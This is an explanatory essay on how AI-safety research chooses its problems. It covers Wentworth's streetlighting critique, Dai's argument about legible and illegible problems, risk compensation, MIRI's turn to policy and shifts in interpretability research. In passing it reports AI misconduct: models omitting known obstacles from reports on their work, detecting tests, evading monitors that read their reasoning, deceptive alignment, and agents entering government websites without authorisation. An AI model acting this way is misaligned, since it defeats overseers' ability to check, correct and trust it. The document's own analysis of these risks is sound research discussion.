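A research portfolio is a hedge only if somebody works on the hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that hardly anybody does. The piece opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. *Streetlighting* in research means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to make or see, not because it matters most. Wentworth thinks most people in AI safety do this, and that their work won't remove any likely obstacle to human survival.

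### How easy work wins

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has learned. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right.

Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance work. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any likely bottleneck. But people can easily see that Bob has produced something, and it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

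Alice is right to leave if she has no way to make progress, and the funders are right that Bob gets things done. But if people across a whole field make the same choices, most researchers end up on easy problems, whether or not those are the valuable ones. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could still turn out to be the right ones.

Something similar may happen inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI also needs a safety strategy, and meets two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and rules out racing. The other's views can be stretched to permit it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and they become company policy though nobody has shown they are correct.

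Wentworth thinks even individual newcomers drift towards easy problems, so selection doesn't explain everything. His third character, Carol, is also studying latent knowledge. She notices that an AI able to tamper with the sensors people use to watch it could hide a fault completely, so nobody could find the fault, fix it and try again. She wonders whether a solution could work without relying on the sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds returns to something easier.

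In Wentworth's account, a researcher chooses the easier problem first and finds reasons for it afterwards. She may say that she is only aiming for marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful. He thinks arguing with her is futile because she will find another reason.

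The evidence for this flinch is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably added some simplifying assumption and then declared the level impossible without it. This illustrates the habit well but doesn't show how common it is among safety researchers. One reader doubted that it happens much, since people in the field earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another thought it was far more common for researchers never to ask what aligning a superintelligence would take. The difference matters because someone who has never asked might change what they work on after one good conversation.

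### How the mix shifts

Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has 100 funded researchers, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year 80% of the easy projects produce results, but only 20% of the hard ones do. Funders renew the projects with results and give the other places to newcomers. After the first year, 40 of the 50 renewed projects are on easy problems.

After one year, 40 people on easy problems and 10 on hard ones keep their funding. If the 50 newcomers split evenly, the field now has 65 people on easy problems and 35 on hard ones. The shift is faster if newcomers instead copy the mix they find when they arrive:

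| Year | On hard problems, if newcomers split evenly | On hard problems, if newcomers copy the field |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 |
| 3 | 24 | 11 |
| 4 | 22 | 5 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 |

If newcomers split evenly between easy and hard problems, the number of researchers working on hard problems settles at 20. Only four of those 20 worked on hard problems the year before, and on average fewer than one is in a third year or later. So a problem that needs a decade of one person's thought will almost never get it.

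Suppose a year's work on a hard problem is worth five times as much as a year's work on an easy one, even after accounting for the hard projects that fail. The field started out producing 300 units of value a year (50 × 5 + 50 × 1). Although the funders backed successful work every time, the field produces only 180 units a year with 20 people on hard problems (20 × 5 + 80 × 1).

But if hard work is worth only half as much as easy work, the same shift raises the total from 75 units to 90. The funders' rule doesn't depend on value, so it produces the same mix in both cases. We would therefore expect a field full of easy projects if Wentworth is right, but we might also see one if he is wrong.

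If returns to effort are logarithmic, the best split is 20 people on hard problems and 80 on easy ones when doubling the effort on the hard problems is worth a quarter as much as doubling it on the easy ones. Researchers who choose problems because they are easy would arrive at the best split only by luck.

### Recruiting people who can see a way in

Wentworth proposes finding people who can make progress on the hard problems, since they will have no reason to avoid them and will have results to show. He thinks such progress takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. Most recruits have instead come through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and he thinks typical science undergraduates aren't skilled enough.

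Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, values physicists' technical knowledge rather than the qualification itself. He later explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can recognize when a problem resembles something familiar and borrow its tools. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to have a community mostly separate from the current field, such as the one that formed around ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

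In the example, better-trained recruits would help by raising the share of hard projects that produce results. If that share rose from 20% to 50%, the number of people working on hard problems would settle at about 29 instead of 20. Recruitment that didn't raise this share would be much less effective. Four in five newcomers would have to choose hard problems just to keep the field evenly divided, and most of them would be gone within a year.

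Physics may not be the right background. A LessWrong reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical training of people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Another reader thought the scarce quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. Funders would have trouble selecting for that quality, because they can't easily tell such a person from someone who is stuck.

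One of ILIAD's organisers was uncomfortable with the praise, found the blanket dismissal of other work silly, and called research on debate, the subject Wentworth gave to Bob, vitally important.

### Whether most plans miss the central difficulty

The charge depends on the claim that current work misses the real bottlenecks. Wentworth assumes this and refers doubters to a series of his own essays and to *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022) by Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time.

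Soares thinks a central difficulty is what he calls the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities at some point start to work in a wide range of new situations but the aims its developers trained into it don't carry over. Evolution shaped humans to have offspring, for example, but humans invented birth control once they became clever enough. Soares reviewed about a dozen plans and concluded that most of them either fail to address this problem or assume it won't arise.

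Most of the conversations in the essay are imaginary, and Soares warns that he has probably misrepresented people, but the exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman uses their own words. They wanted an AI's goals to update correctly when its picture of the world changes. For instance, a program trained to spot collapsed lungs may learn to look for the chest drains doctors use to treat them, because the drains are easier to see.

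Their benchmark was a toy version of this. In the labelled pictures, a face's expression always matched the word written on it, but in the unlabelled pictures it might not. If the program is shown a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, it should detect that either the expression or the word could explain the labels it was given, and prompt a person to say which one counts.

Soares agreed that this was worth building and said it would be embarrassing not to try. But he couldn't see how it helped anyone point a far more capable system at a chosen goal. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He worried that describing image classifiers as "aligned" would give people a false sense of progress.

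Gorman replied that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will appear, so researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now. Gorman hoped that some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong added that they had chosen a toy problem after many years of work on the theory. In Armstrong's view, philosophy and mathematics had taken them as far as they could for the time being, and the experiments were already producing theoretical insights.

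Armstrong doesn't look much like Carol. He spent years on the hard version before turning to an easier one, as a researcher with good judgement might. But he also gave the kind of reason Wentworth would expect from someone who had flinched, and an outsider reading the exchange has no good way to tell whether he changed problems out of good judgement or because he flinched.

Soares's complaint is about neglectedness. He considers the problem "normally hard" and thinks very little effort is going into it. He would be much more hopeful if 200 people were pursuing 100 fairly independent approaches, even if he expected each one to fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. That chance would be much lower if all the approaches relied on the same mistaken assumption.

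The essay supports Wentworth's premise less than it first appears to. Soares says he is offering a window into his thinking, not a full argument for it. He also doesn't expect weaker systems to give much more warning of the sharp left turn than they already have, so the encouraging results of 2025 are not evidence against him. That makes his view consistent, but also very hard to test before it is too late.

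### The replies

The most direct reply to Wentworth is that he has given a sensible practice a disparaging name. The reviewer who disputed his account of MATS also wrote that much of the supposed streetlighting "is actually correct prioritization by tractability". If a hard problem is five times as important as an easy one but only a tenth as tractable, and both get the same resources, the easy one is the better choice.

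They usually don't get the same resources. In the example above, selection left four times as many people on easy problems as on hard ones. With that much neglect, the hard problem becomes twice as good a use of the next researcher. So tractability can justify some people working on easy problems, but it can't by itself justify nearly everyone doing so. (Companies also have their own reasons to pay for problems that their leaders already understand, which is a separate argument against adding to that work.)

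Leo Gao, another LessWrong reader, argued that work on easier problems can contribute to solving the hard one even when it doesn't appear to. For years, sceptics said that neural networks only matched patterns and were no progress towards real intelligence. The sceptics were right about many of the networks' faults, but making the networks larger turned out to be enormous progress, and people who pursued general intelligence more directly did no better.

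Wentworth accepts this up to a point. His test is whether a piece of work will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and many other things have changed, and he thinks most work on aligning current kinds of models fails it. Gao suggested four lines of research that might pass, including deliberately building misaligned models to study. Wentworth judged all four basically useless for aligning an AI much smarter than people, and softened that judgment only for some mathematical work on how networks learn.

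He was kinder to interpretability, which he thought was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. Soares endorsed it too. This is a big exception, because interpretability was the largest branch of safety research in Silva and Oduro's count. Wentworth still thinks 90% of interpretability work is bad, but it is hard to call the safety field mostly misdirected when so much of its research is in roughly the area the critics favor.

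Gao also pointed out that most work in any field is of little use. He estimated that at least 90% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, do nothing to bring general AI closer, yet progress toward it has been alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that the problem is worse in alignment because the bad work also attracts the most followers. Gao replied that this had been true of AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably models improve with size.

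The comparison is encouraging for funders willing to back unpopular work, since a few such funders were enough to get modern AI built. But larger models gave visibly better results, so the doubters eventually had to concede. Research on aligning systems that people can't check has no comparable measure of progress, so a good idea could stay unpopular until it was too late to use.

Wentworth may be wrong about who is stuck. One reader thought that the known objections to latent-knowledge research and to debate apply to the worst case and don't rule out combining partial solutions. On that view, Alice stopped at the first obstacle. In Wu's model of unknown difficulty, it can also be right to return to an abandoned approach after others have failed. A reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but disliked the idea that all good work has to aim at a stated problem, since researchers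 with good taste can also do good work by following their curiosity.

### Counting fellowship projects

Alice and Bob would start in fellowships, so fellowship project lists are a natural place to look for streetlighting. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that four programmes list publicly: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each project and stream with its research themes to see which themes the field is directing new researchers towards.

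A count like this shows which subjects mentors offer to teach, including any gaps. If hardly any projects dealt with a system's aims failing to carry over to new situations, that would support Soares's complaint about neglect. But the count can't show how hard the projects are, because projects on the same theme can differ in difficulty. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems with measurable progress, and both kinds of work would be labelled "interpretability".

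Themes also overlap. One of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026, on detecting internal signs of deception and stopping a model before it acts, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If each label counts once, that project counts toward three themes and the shares add up to more than 100%. A mentor stream may also take several people where a project takes one, so a theme's share of entries can differ from its share of researchers.

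Fellowships last only a few months, and mentors have good reason to offer projects a beginner can finish. Their lists will probably look easier than the field as a whole, which biases the test in Wentworth's favour.

They are an even worse test of his selection mechanism, because selection happens later, when some people get more funding and others leave. In the worked example, newcomers chose hard problems half the time every year. Counting their projects would have suggested that the field was evenly split between hard and easy problems, when four-fifths of all researchers were working on easy ones.

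Records over a longer period are more useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, and finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. If funders take years to react to results, selection will be much slower than the yearly rounds in the example, and a neglected direction will have longer to produce results before its researchers leave.

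### Telling streetlighting from good judgement

A funder could test whether short grants push researchers towards easy problems. It could take researchers who have already won a one-year grant and use a lottery to give half of them five years of guaranteed money instead. If they had chosen their topics on merit, the longer grants should make little difference to what they work on. If many of the lottery winners switched to harder problems, the short grants had probably been influencing their choice. Some would switch for a good reason, because slow work is more feasible over five years, so the funder should also ask everyone beforehand which problem they think matters most.

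It would also help to track people who leave hard problems and ask them why. Wentworth's Alice left because she could find no way to make progress. If most leavers say instead that they had ideas but ran out of money, funders are losing useful work and could fix that fairly cheaply. If most were stuck, better training would be more promising.

For a particular project, the best evidence is a commitment made in advance. Carol can always find a reason why her easier problem matters, but it is more difficult to write down which harder problem the work should help with, by when, and what result would make her stop. Armstrong and Gorman could have named a more capable kind of system on which their method ought to work, then tried it there. Success wouldn't prove that the method would keep working through a sharp left turn, but repeated failure would be a strong sign that work on the toy problem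 wouldn't help with the harder one.

Expert ratings are less helpful here, because the 2025 survey's wording favoured work with quick, measurable results.

Anthropic's interpretability team is a current case, since its turn to nearer-term work looks a lot like a move to easier problems. One reason Lindsey gives for the turn is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more. That is a reason to think the work has become more important, not just easier. Researchers can check the claim by testing whether tools that look inside a model catch hidden misbehaviour that text monitors miss, and whether they still do so on the next, more capable model.

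## The case for problems that decision-makers do not see

Wentworth's streetlighting criticism is that work on easy problems achieves too little. Wei Dai (2025), a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, goes further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, arguing that some safety work can make the world more dangerous even when it succeeds.

### The argument

A *legible problem* is one that company leaders and policymakers understand well enough to hold back deployment while it is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot, so leaders will probably deploy an AI whether or not anyone has solved it. Dai admits that problems really lie on a spectrum between the two. The argument has four steps:

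1. Leaders won't deploy a very powerful AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They will deploy it despite serious problems they don't understand.
3. Solving the understood problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the obscure problems, some of which could be catastrophic.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems, like research on making AI more capable, has low or even negative expected value. Obscure problems are also likely to be neglected, because researchers and funders tend to miss them too.

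The idea came from Dai's puzzling reaction to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often called for more philosophers to do this work, yet felt bad about the news. Dai's real wish was for more people to work on the problems that companies weren't already worried about.

Legible problems are easy to name. Most companies would hold back a model that announced a wish to exterminate humanity or helped people to build biological weapons on request. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible ones, expecting readers to dismiss them as unreal, but so many people asked that a list soon followed. It includes these three:

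- Human morality may be largely a product of competition for status, which amplifies arbitrary parts of what people value. An AI that faithfully served people's moral views could then do frightening things.
- AI could corrupt its users' values, either by manipulating them or by giving them enormous power.
- AI systems may be poor at philosophy, although people will rely on them for safety research and for decisions about the long-term future.

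An AI could do exactly what its developers intend and still leave all three problems unsolved, and solving them may take a long time. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding how philosophical reasoning works, which could take decades.

### A race between two problems

A small model with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. Suppose researchers solve an understood problem at a rate of a = 0.2 per year, which takes five years on average, and an obscure one at a rate of b = 0.1 per year, which takes ten. Leaders deploy as soon as the understood problem is solved, and disaster follows if the obscure one is still unsolved.

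So everything depends on which solution comes first. While both problems are open, the chance of solving the understood one in the next moment is proportional to a, and the chance of solving the obscure one is proportional to b. The chance of disaster is therefore

a ÷ (a + b)

or 67%. Doubling a raises it to 80%, while doubling b lowers it to 50%. Doubling both leaves it at 67%, so a safety field that doubles in size without changing its mix of work makes deployment earlier but no safer.

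Now suppose deployment comes after exactly five years, whether or not the problems are solved, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Either problem causes a disaster if it is still unsolved then. The chance of avoiding disaster is (1 − e^(−5a)) × (1 − e^(−5b)), or 25%.

| Research | Chance of disaster if leaders wait for the understood problem | Chance of disaster if deployment comes in five years regardless |
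|---|---|---|
| As now | 67% | 75% |
| Twice the rate on the understood problem | 80% | 66% |
| Twice the rate on the obscure problem | 50% | 60% |

With a fixed date, work on the understood problem can't bring deployment forward, so it only reduces risk. Doubling *a* adds 13 points of risk if leaders will wait and removes 9 if the date is fixed. Someone unsure which column describes the world can weight each by its probability. In this example, doubling *a* raises expected risk only if there is more than about a 41% chance that leaders will wait.

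Doubling b helps in both columns, but the table assumes that doubling either rate is equally feasible. There may be no known way to double the rate of progress on the nature of philosophical reasoning. Dai claims that obscure problems are the better choice when other things, including tractability, are equal.

### Explaining a problem or solving it

Dai thinks the most valuable work is helping leaders understand obscure problems. If leaders understand a problem before they deploy, they will also wait for it to be solved. In the model, explaining the obscure problem at a rate m has the same effect as solving it at that rate, and the chance of disaster becomes a ÷ (a + b + m).

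Explaining the problem is more effective because a solution may never reach working systems if decision-makers don't recognise the problem. If they ignore half of all solutions to problems they don't understand, the initial chance of disaster is 83%. Doubling b lowers it to 75%, while explaining the problem at a rate of 0.1 without changing b lowers it to 58%.

Successfully explaining a problem to leaders also changes which work is useful. Suppose there is a second obscure problem, which researchers also solve at a rate of 0.1, and leaders again adopt every solution. Disaster follows if either obscure problem is open at deployment, which has an 83% chance. Doubling the work on one of them lowers this to 77%. If leaders already understand that problem and wait for its solution before deploying, the chance of disaster is only 42%, but doubling the work on it raises the chance to 53%, because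 deployment then comes sooner, when the other obscure problem is more likely to be open.

Dai therefore advises organisations to change direction when their problem becomes widely understood, although their staff and funding will make that difficult. Dai also criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for concentrating its public warnings on a takeover by misaligned AI, because a breakthrough in alignment would remove the public's reason for holding AI back while the other problems remained.

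One way around this is to persuade leaders that there are important problems they can't see, so that they stop treating a short list of solved problems as permission to go ahead. But a leader who accepts that has no obvious way to tell when it is safe to deploy. Dai argues that humanity shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now, and should instead stop development and search patiently until it seems to have found all the most important considerations.

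### When safety work backfires

Safety work can do harm even if there is only one danger and everybody understands it. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) applies to AI the old idea that people drive more dangerously in safer cars. Trammell imagines a laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after outsiders have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). If humanity survives, the laboratory gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k.

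If k is 1 and S is 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. If S doubles to 4, the laboratory triples the capability to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes survival less likely, even though the laboratory responds sensibly by its own standards.

Trammell says this result depends on the formula chosen for survival, and doesn't claim that the effect is large for AI. The result also requires a laboratory that is holding back because of the danger. A commenter replied that AI companies are hardly holding back, in which case safety work has little restraint to weaken. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint could grow once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

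### Whether known problems delay release

Dai's argument depends on the same restraint from decision-makers, and many readers doubted that they would show it. One called this "the halt assumption" and pointed to July 2025, when the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". That highly legible problem did not prevent the contract. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if they had been clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

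Dai replied that the argument still holds for whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. That is true, but it makes the charge much narrower, because company leaders' understanding of a problem is no longer enough to show that working on it is harmful. In the case of Carlsmith's job, one reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the document setting out how its models should behave was poor. The reader argued that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse document.

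OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 are a better test, because the company held back one model and released the next. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release because of the poor results on honest reporting and authorised scope. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

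So known problems can stop a release, but Zeff calls this a rare case, and the delay was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the successor, came out on 17 November, less than seven weeks after the start of October. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the report's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release in that line, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

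OpenAI knew about all of these faults, published them and released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. Honest reporting, one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, was still unsolved. The company seems to have wanted its models to clear a bar, as its head of safety systems put it, rather than to be free of known faults. Dai is right that helping a model clear that bar brings its release forward, but work on a fault that the company is willing to tolerate doesn't have that effect.

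Outside pressure may determine which faults those are. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will try to satisfy them, so whether it adopts a safety measure may depend little on how much the measure reduces risk. This supports Dai's second step, because people don't press a company about a problem they have never heard of.

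It is harder to know what happens to models that companies have not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reports that more than two dozen sources see the gap between AI's power and human control growing dangerously fast. Delaying a model's public launch does not address the risks that arise before release. A company can still use the model internally, and one of Dai's readers pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training.

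Doubts that leaders would delay deployment also weaken Dai's preferred remedy, which is to make obscure problems legible to them. If the deployment date is fixed, explaining a problem to leaders helps only if it attracts researchers or money, while direct work on the problem still helps. A funder who thinks leaders ignore known problems should therefore worry less about work on legible problems, but also expect less from making other problems legible.

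### Whether the visible problems have to come first

RLHF, the method of training models on people's ratings, is the usual example of safety work that may have done harm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues mainly that researchers can't work productively on the harder problems until the basic solutions exist. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. More ambitious methods such as debate also use much of the same machinery.

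The race model can include this effect. Work on the understood problem lowers the chance of disaster if it speeds up progress on the obscure problem by a larger proportion than progress on the understood one. With the original figures, a project that adds 0.02 to a is worthwhile if it also adds more than 0.01 to b. But if nobody can start on the obscure problem until the understood one is completely solved, and leaders deploy at that moment, disaster is certain. Christiano's defence therefore works best if researchers can learn something from partial solutions, or if leaders deploy some time after the understood problem is solved.

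Christiano also denies that RLHF brought powerful AI much closer. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, sped up its arrival by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose success was worth roughly an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anybody could use, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. He added that the public would soon have discovered what language models could do without ChatGPT, probably when GPT-4 came out.

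Neither estimate comes from a measurement, and they differ enormously. A few days is a small loss for a method that later alignment research builds on. If Habryka is closer to the truth, the loss was large, but it still has to be weighed against what researchers learned.

Wentworth replied to Dai that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as his central example. But he was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing good things because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI is harmful only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

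Christiano had already considered the worry that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. He argues that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or can produce realistic failures to study by deliberately using weak supervisors and having stronger ones check the results. Dai responds to the prerequisite argument by asking whether there are even less legible problems than the ones Christiano hopes to reach, which would be safer and more valuable to work on.

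### Whether obscure problems are obscure for a reason

The reader who questioned the halt assumption also suggested that a problem's legibility might track its importance fairly well. In that case, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai replied by citing a philosopher who thought such problems were important but found little interest in them among AI researchers. This shows that at least one qualified person disagrees with the field's priorities, but not that the field is wrong.

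The same reader thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after people had built an advanced AI, as long as the AI let them correct it. Dai's objection, the first item on the list above, is that the people correcting it may have frightening values. The reader accepted this as a real drawback but thought it might be more tractable than Dai assumed. Postponing the problems also requires an AI good enough at philosophy to help with them, and Dai doubts that this ability will come automatically.

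Another reader argued that the best time to work on a danger is when it has just become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in real models and test their remedies. Problems tend to become more tractable as they become more legible, so "other things being equal" may hold for very few real choices. However, a problem that everybody can see will attract other researchers, and each additional researcher will add less.

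Another reader thought much of the disagreement was about forecasting. Many researchers who work on today's models also choose problems that company leaders don't yet take seriously, but they expect those problems to become obvious as AI improves, and want to have solutions ready. Dai expects some of the philosophical problems to stay obscure until it is too late. If the researchers are right about their problems, there is little need to spend money on explaining them, because leaders will come to see them anyway.

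Dai says that some of the listed problems have become more legible over the years. To find out why, a funder could take the problems that researchers were warning about ten years ago and ask company leaders which ones they now recognise, and whether they learned about them from researchers' explanations or from watching models fail.

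## Two programmes that stopped seeking a full solution

Two research efforts changed direction for a different reason from the one Dai gives. After years on a very hard problem, the people running them no longer expected to solve it in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its mathematical research to campaign for a halt to AI development. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now look for partial explanations that will be useful soon.

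### The institute's mathematics

MIRI used the example of chess to explain its approach in its 2014 technical agenda. In 1950, almost half a century before a machine beat the world champion, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly on a fast enough computer. MIRI thought nobody could describe even such an idealised program for safe AI. It argued that if we wouldn't know what program to write with unlimited computing power, we are confused about the problem itself, and faster computers won't help.

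One of its problems concerns an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI reasons in a formal system T, and wants a successor that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the design, the AI needs to know that if T proves an action safe, then it is safe. Write P for "this action is safe" and □P for "T proves P". A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way:

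if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

The AI can trust its successor's proof only for actions it can already prove safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. If T, the AI's proof system, proved for every statement that a proof in T implies the statement is true, it would prove false statements too. The AI could give its successor a weaker system, which T may be able to prove sound, but the next successor would then need an even weaker one.

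In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the institute found a way round part of this problem. Their method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The probabilities work like prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. The method sets them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If tickets saying that some distant digit of pi is a 7 stayed at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling them for an average profit of about 20 cents each, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The method also learns to trust its own future probabilities. This is weaker than trust based on proof, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

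This solved a problem the institute had set itself, but it was far too slow to run on anything useful, and nobody has turned it into a way to align a working AI. Other ideas from the early years outlasted the agenda. A 2019 paper that Garrabrant co-wrote introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training because it has inferred that it is in training. Anthropic later made detecting such models one of the main aims of its interpretability research.

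### From mathematics to a halt

In 2017 the institute began new projects that involved more programming and aimed at AI that people could understand from the start. In its 2018 update, it announced that it would keep this research private by default because the results might also help people build more powerful AI. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on the projects and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths.

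In its January 2024 strategy update, the institute put policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It would still support some alignment research, but now thought the work less likely to succeed in time unless policy gave researchers longer. That June it announced that Garrabrant's team was leaving to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute's position in 2026 is that AI development should stop until alignment is solved.

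Besides the slow research, AI was advancing much faster than the institute had hoped. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the public and policymakers also proved more willing to listen to its warnings than it had expected. So research became less valuable at about the same time as campaigning became more valuable. Neither development is evidence that the mathematics can't be done.

The mathematicians' obvious alternative was to study the kind of AI that companies were building. The institute published an agenda for aligning machine-learning systems in 2016, but did little with it after some of its authors left. People who think the institute misjudged the 2010s usually point to this choice of research rather than the later turn to policy. Garrabrant's team carried on elsewhere, so the turn to policy changed how the institute used its money and its leaders' time more than it changed what the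 theorists worked on.

The institute may have had good reasons for keeping its work from 2017 to 2020 private, but that makes it hard for outside researchers to learn much from the projects' failure.

### Anthropic's bet

Interpretability has a better public record. In 2023 Anthropic called its plan to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand a "big, risky bet". It reasoned that if other safety methods went well, they would produce models that pass even very hard tests, and that such a model might be aligned or might only be clever enough to appear so. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It hoped to check a model as a programmer reviews suspicious code.

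Some evidence suggested that this could work. Members of the team had found understandable mechanisms in image models and then in small language models, including one that seemed to account for much of the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Anthropic also committed to changing direction if other work looked more promising.

The main obstacle in 2023 was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted to resolve superposition before working out how to scale the methods to large models.

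A network with two neurons can hold three concepts if it gives each one a direction:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score for a concept, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of the neurons' values after each is multiplied by the matching number in that concept's row. When only A is present, A scores 1 while B and C score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. When A and B are both present, each scores only 0.5. The arrangement works well if concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts. But neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it seems to mean nothing in particular when studied alone.

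Researchers tried to untangle this with *sparse autoencoders*. These are second networks that rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. In the usual design, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

A larger λ gives a shorter and more readable description, but usually a less accurate one.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. The model may contain a billion or more, so this could be about 3% of them. Researchers had also begun to trace how features connect. For example, when a person asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin".

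Even with a complete list of features and connections, researchers would still have to show that the explanation leaves out nothing important. For example, they could replace the network's internal activity with what the explanation predicts and check that the network performs as well as before.

Amodei was betting strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

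### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but could not tell how useful the reduction was. Some error always remained, and nobody knew how small it needed to be.

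The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a detector built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget chosen information. They were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether the model contains facts about a person. The team judged this useful, but not enough to justify the field's investment.

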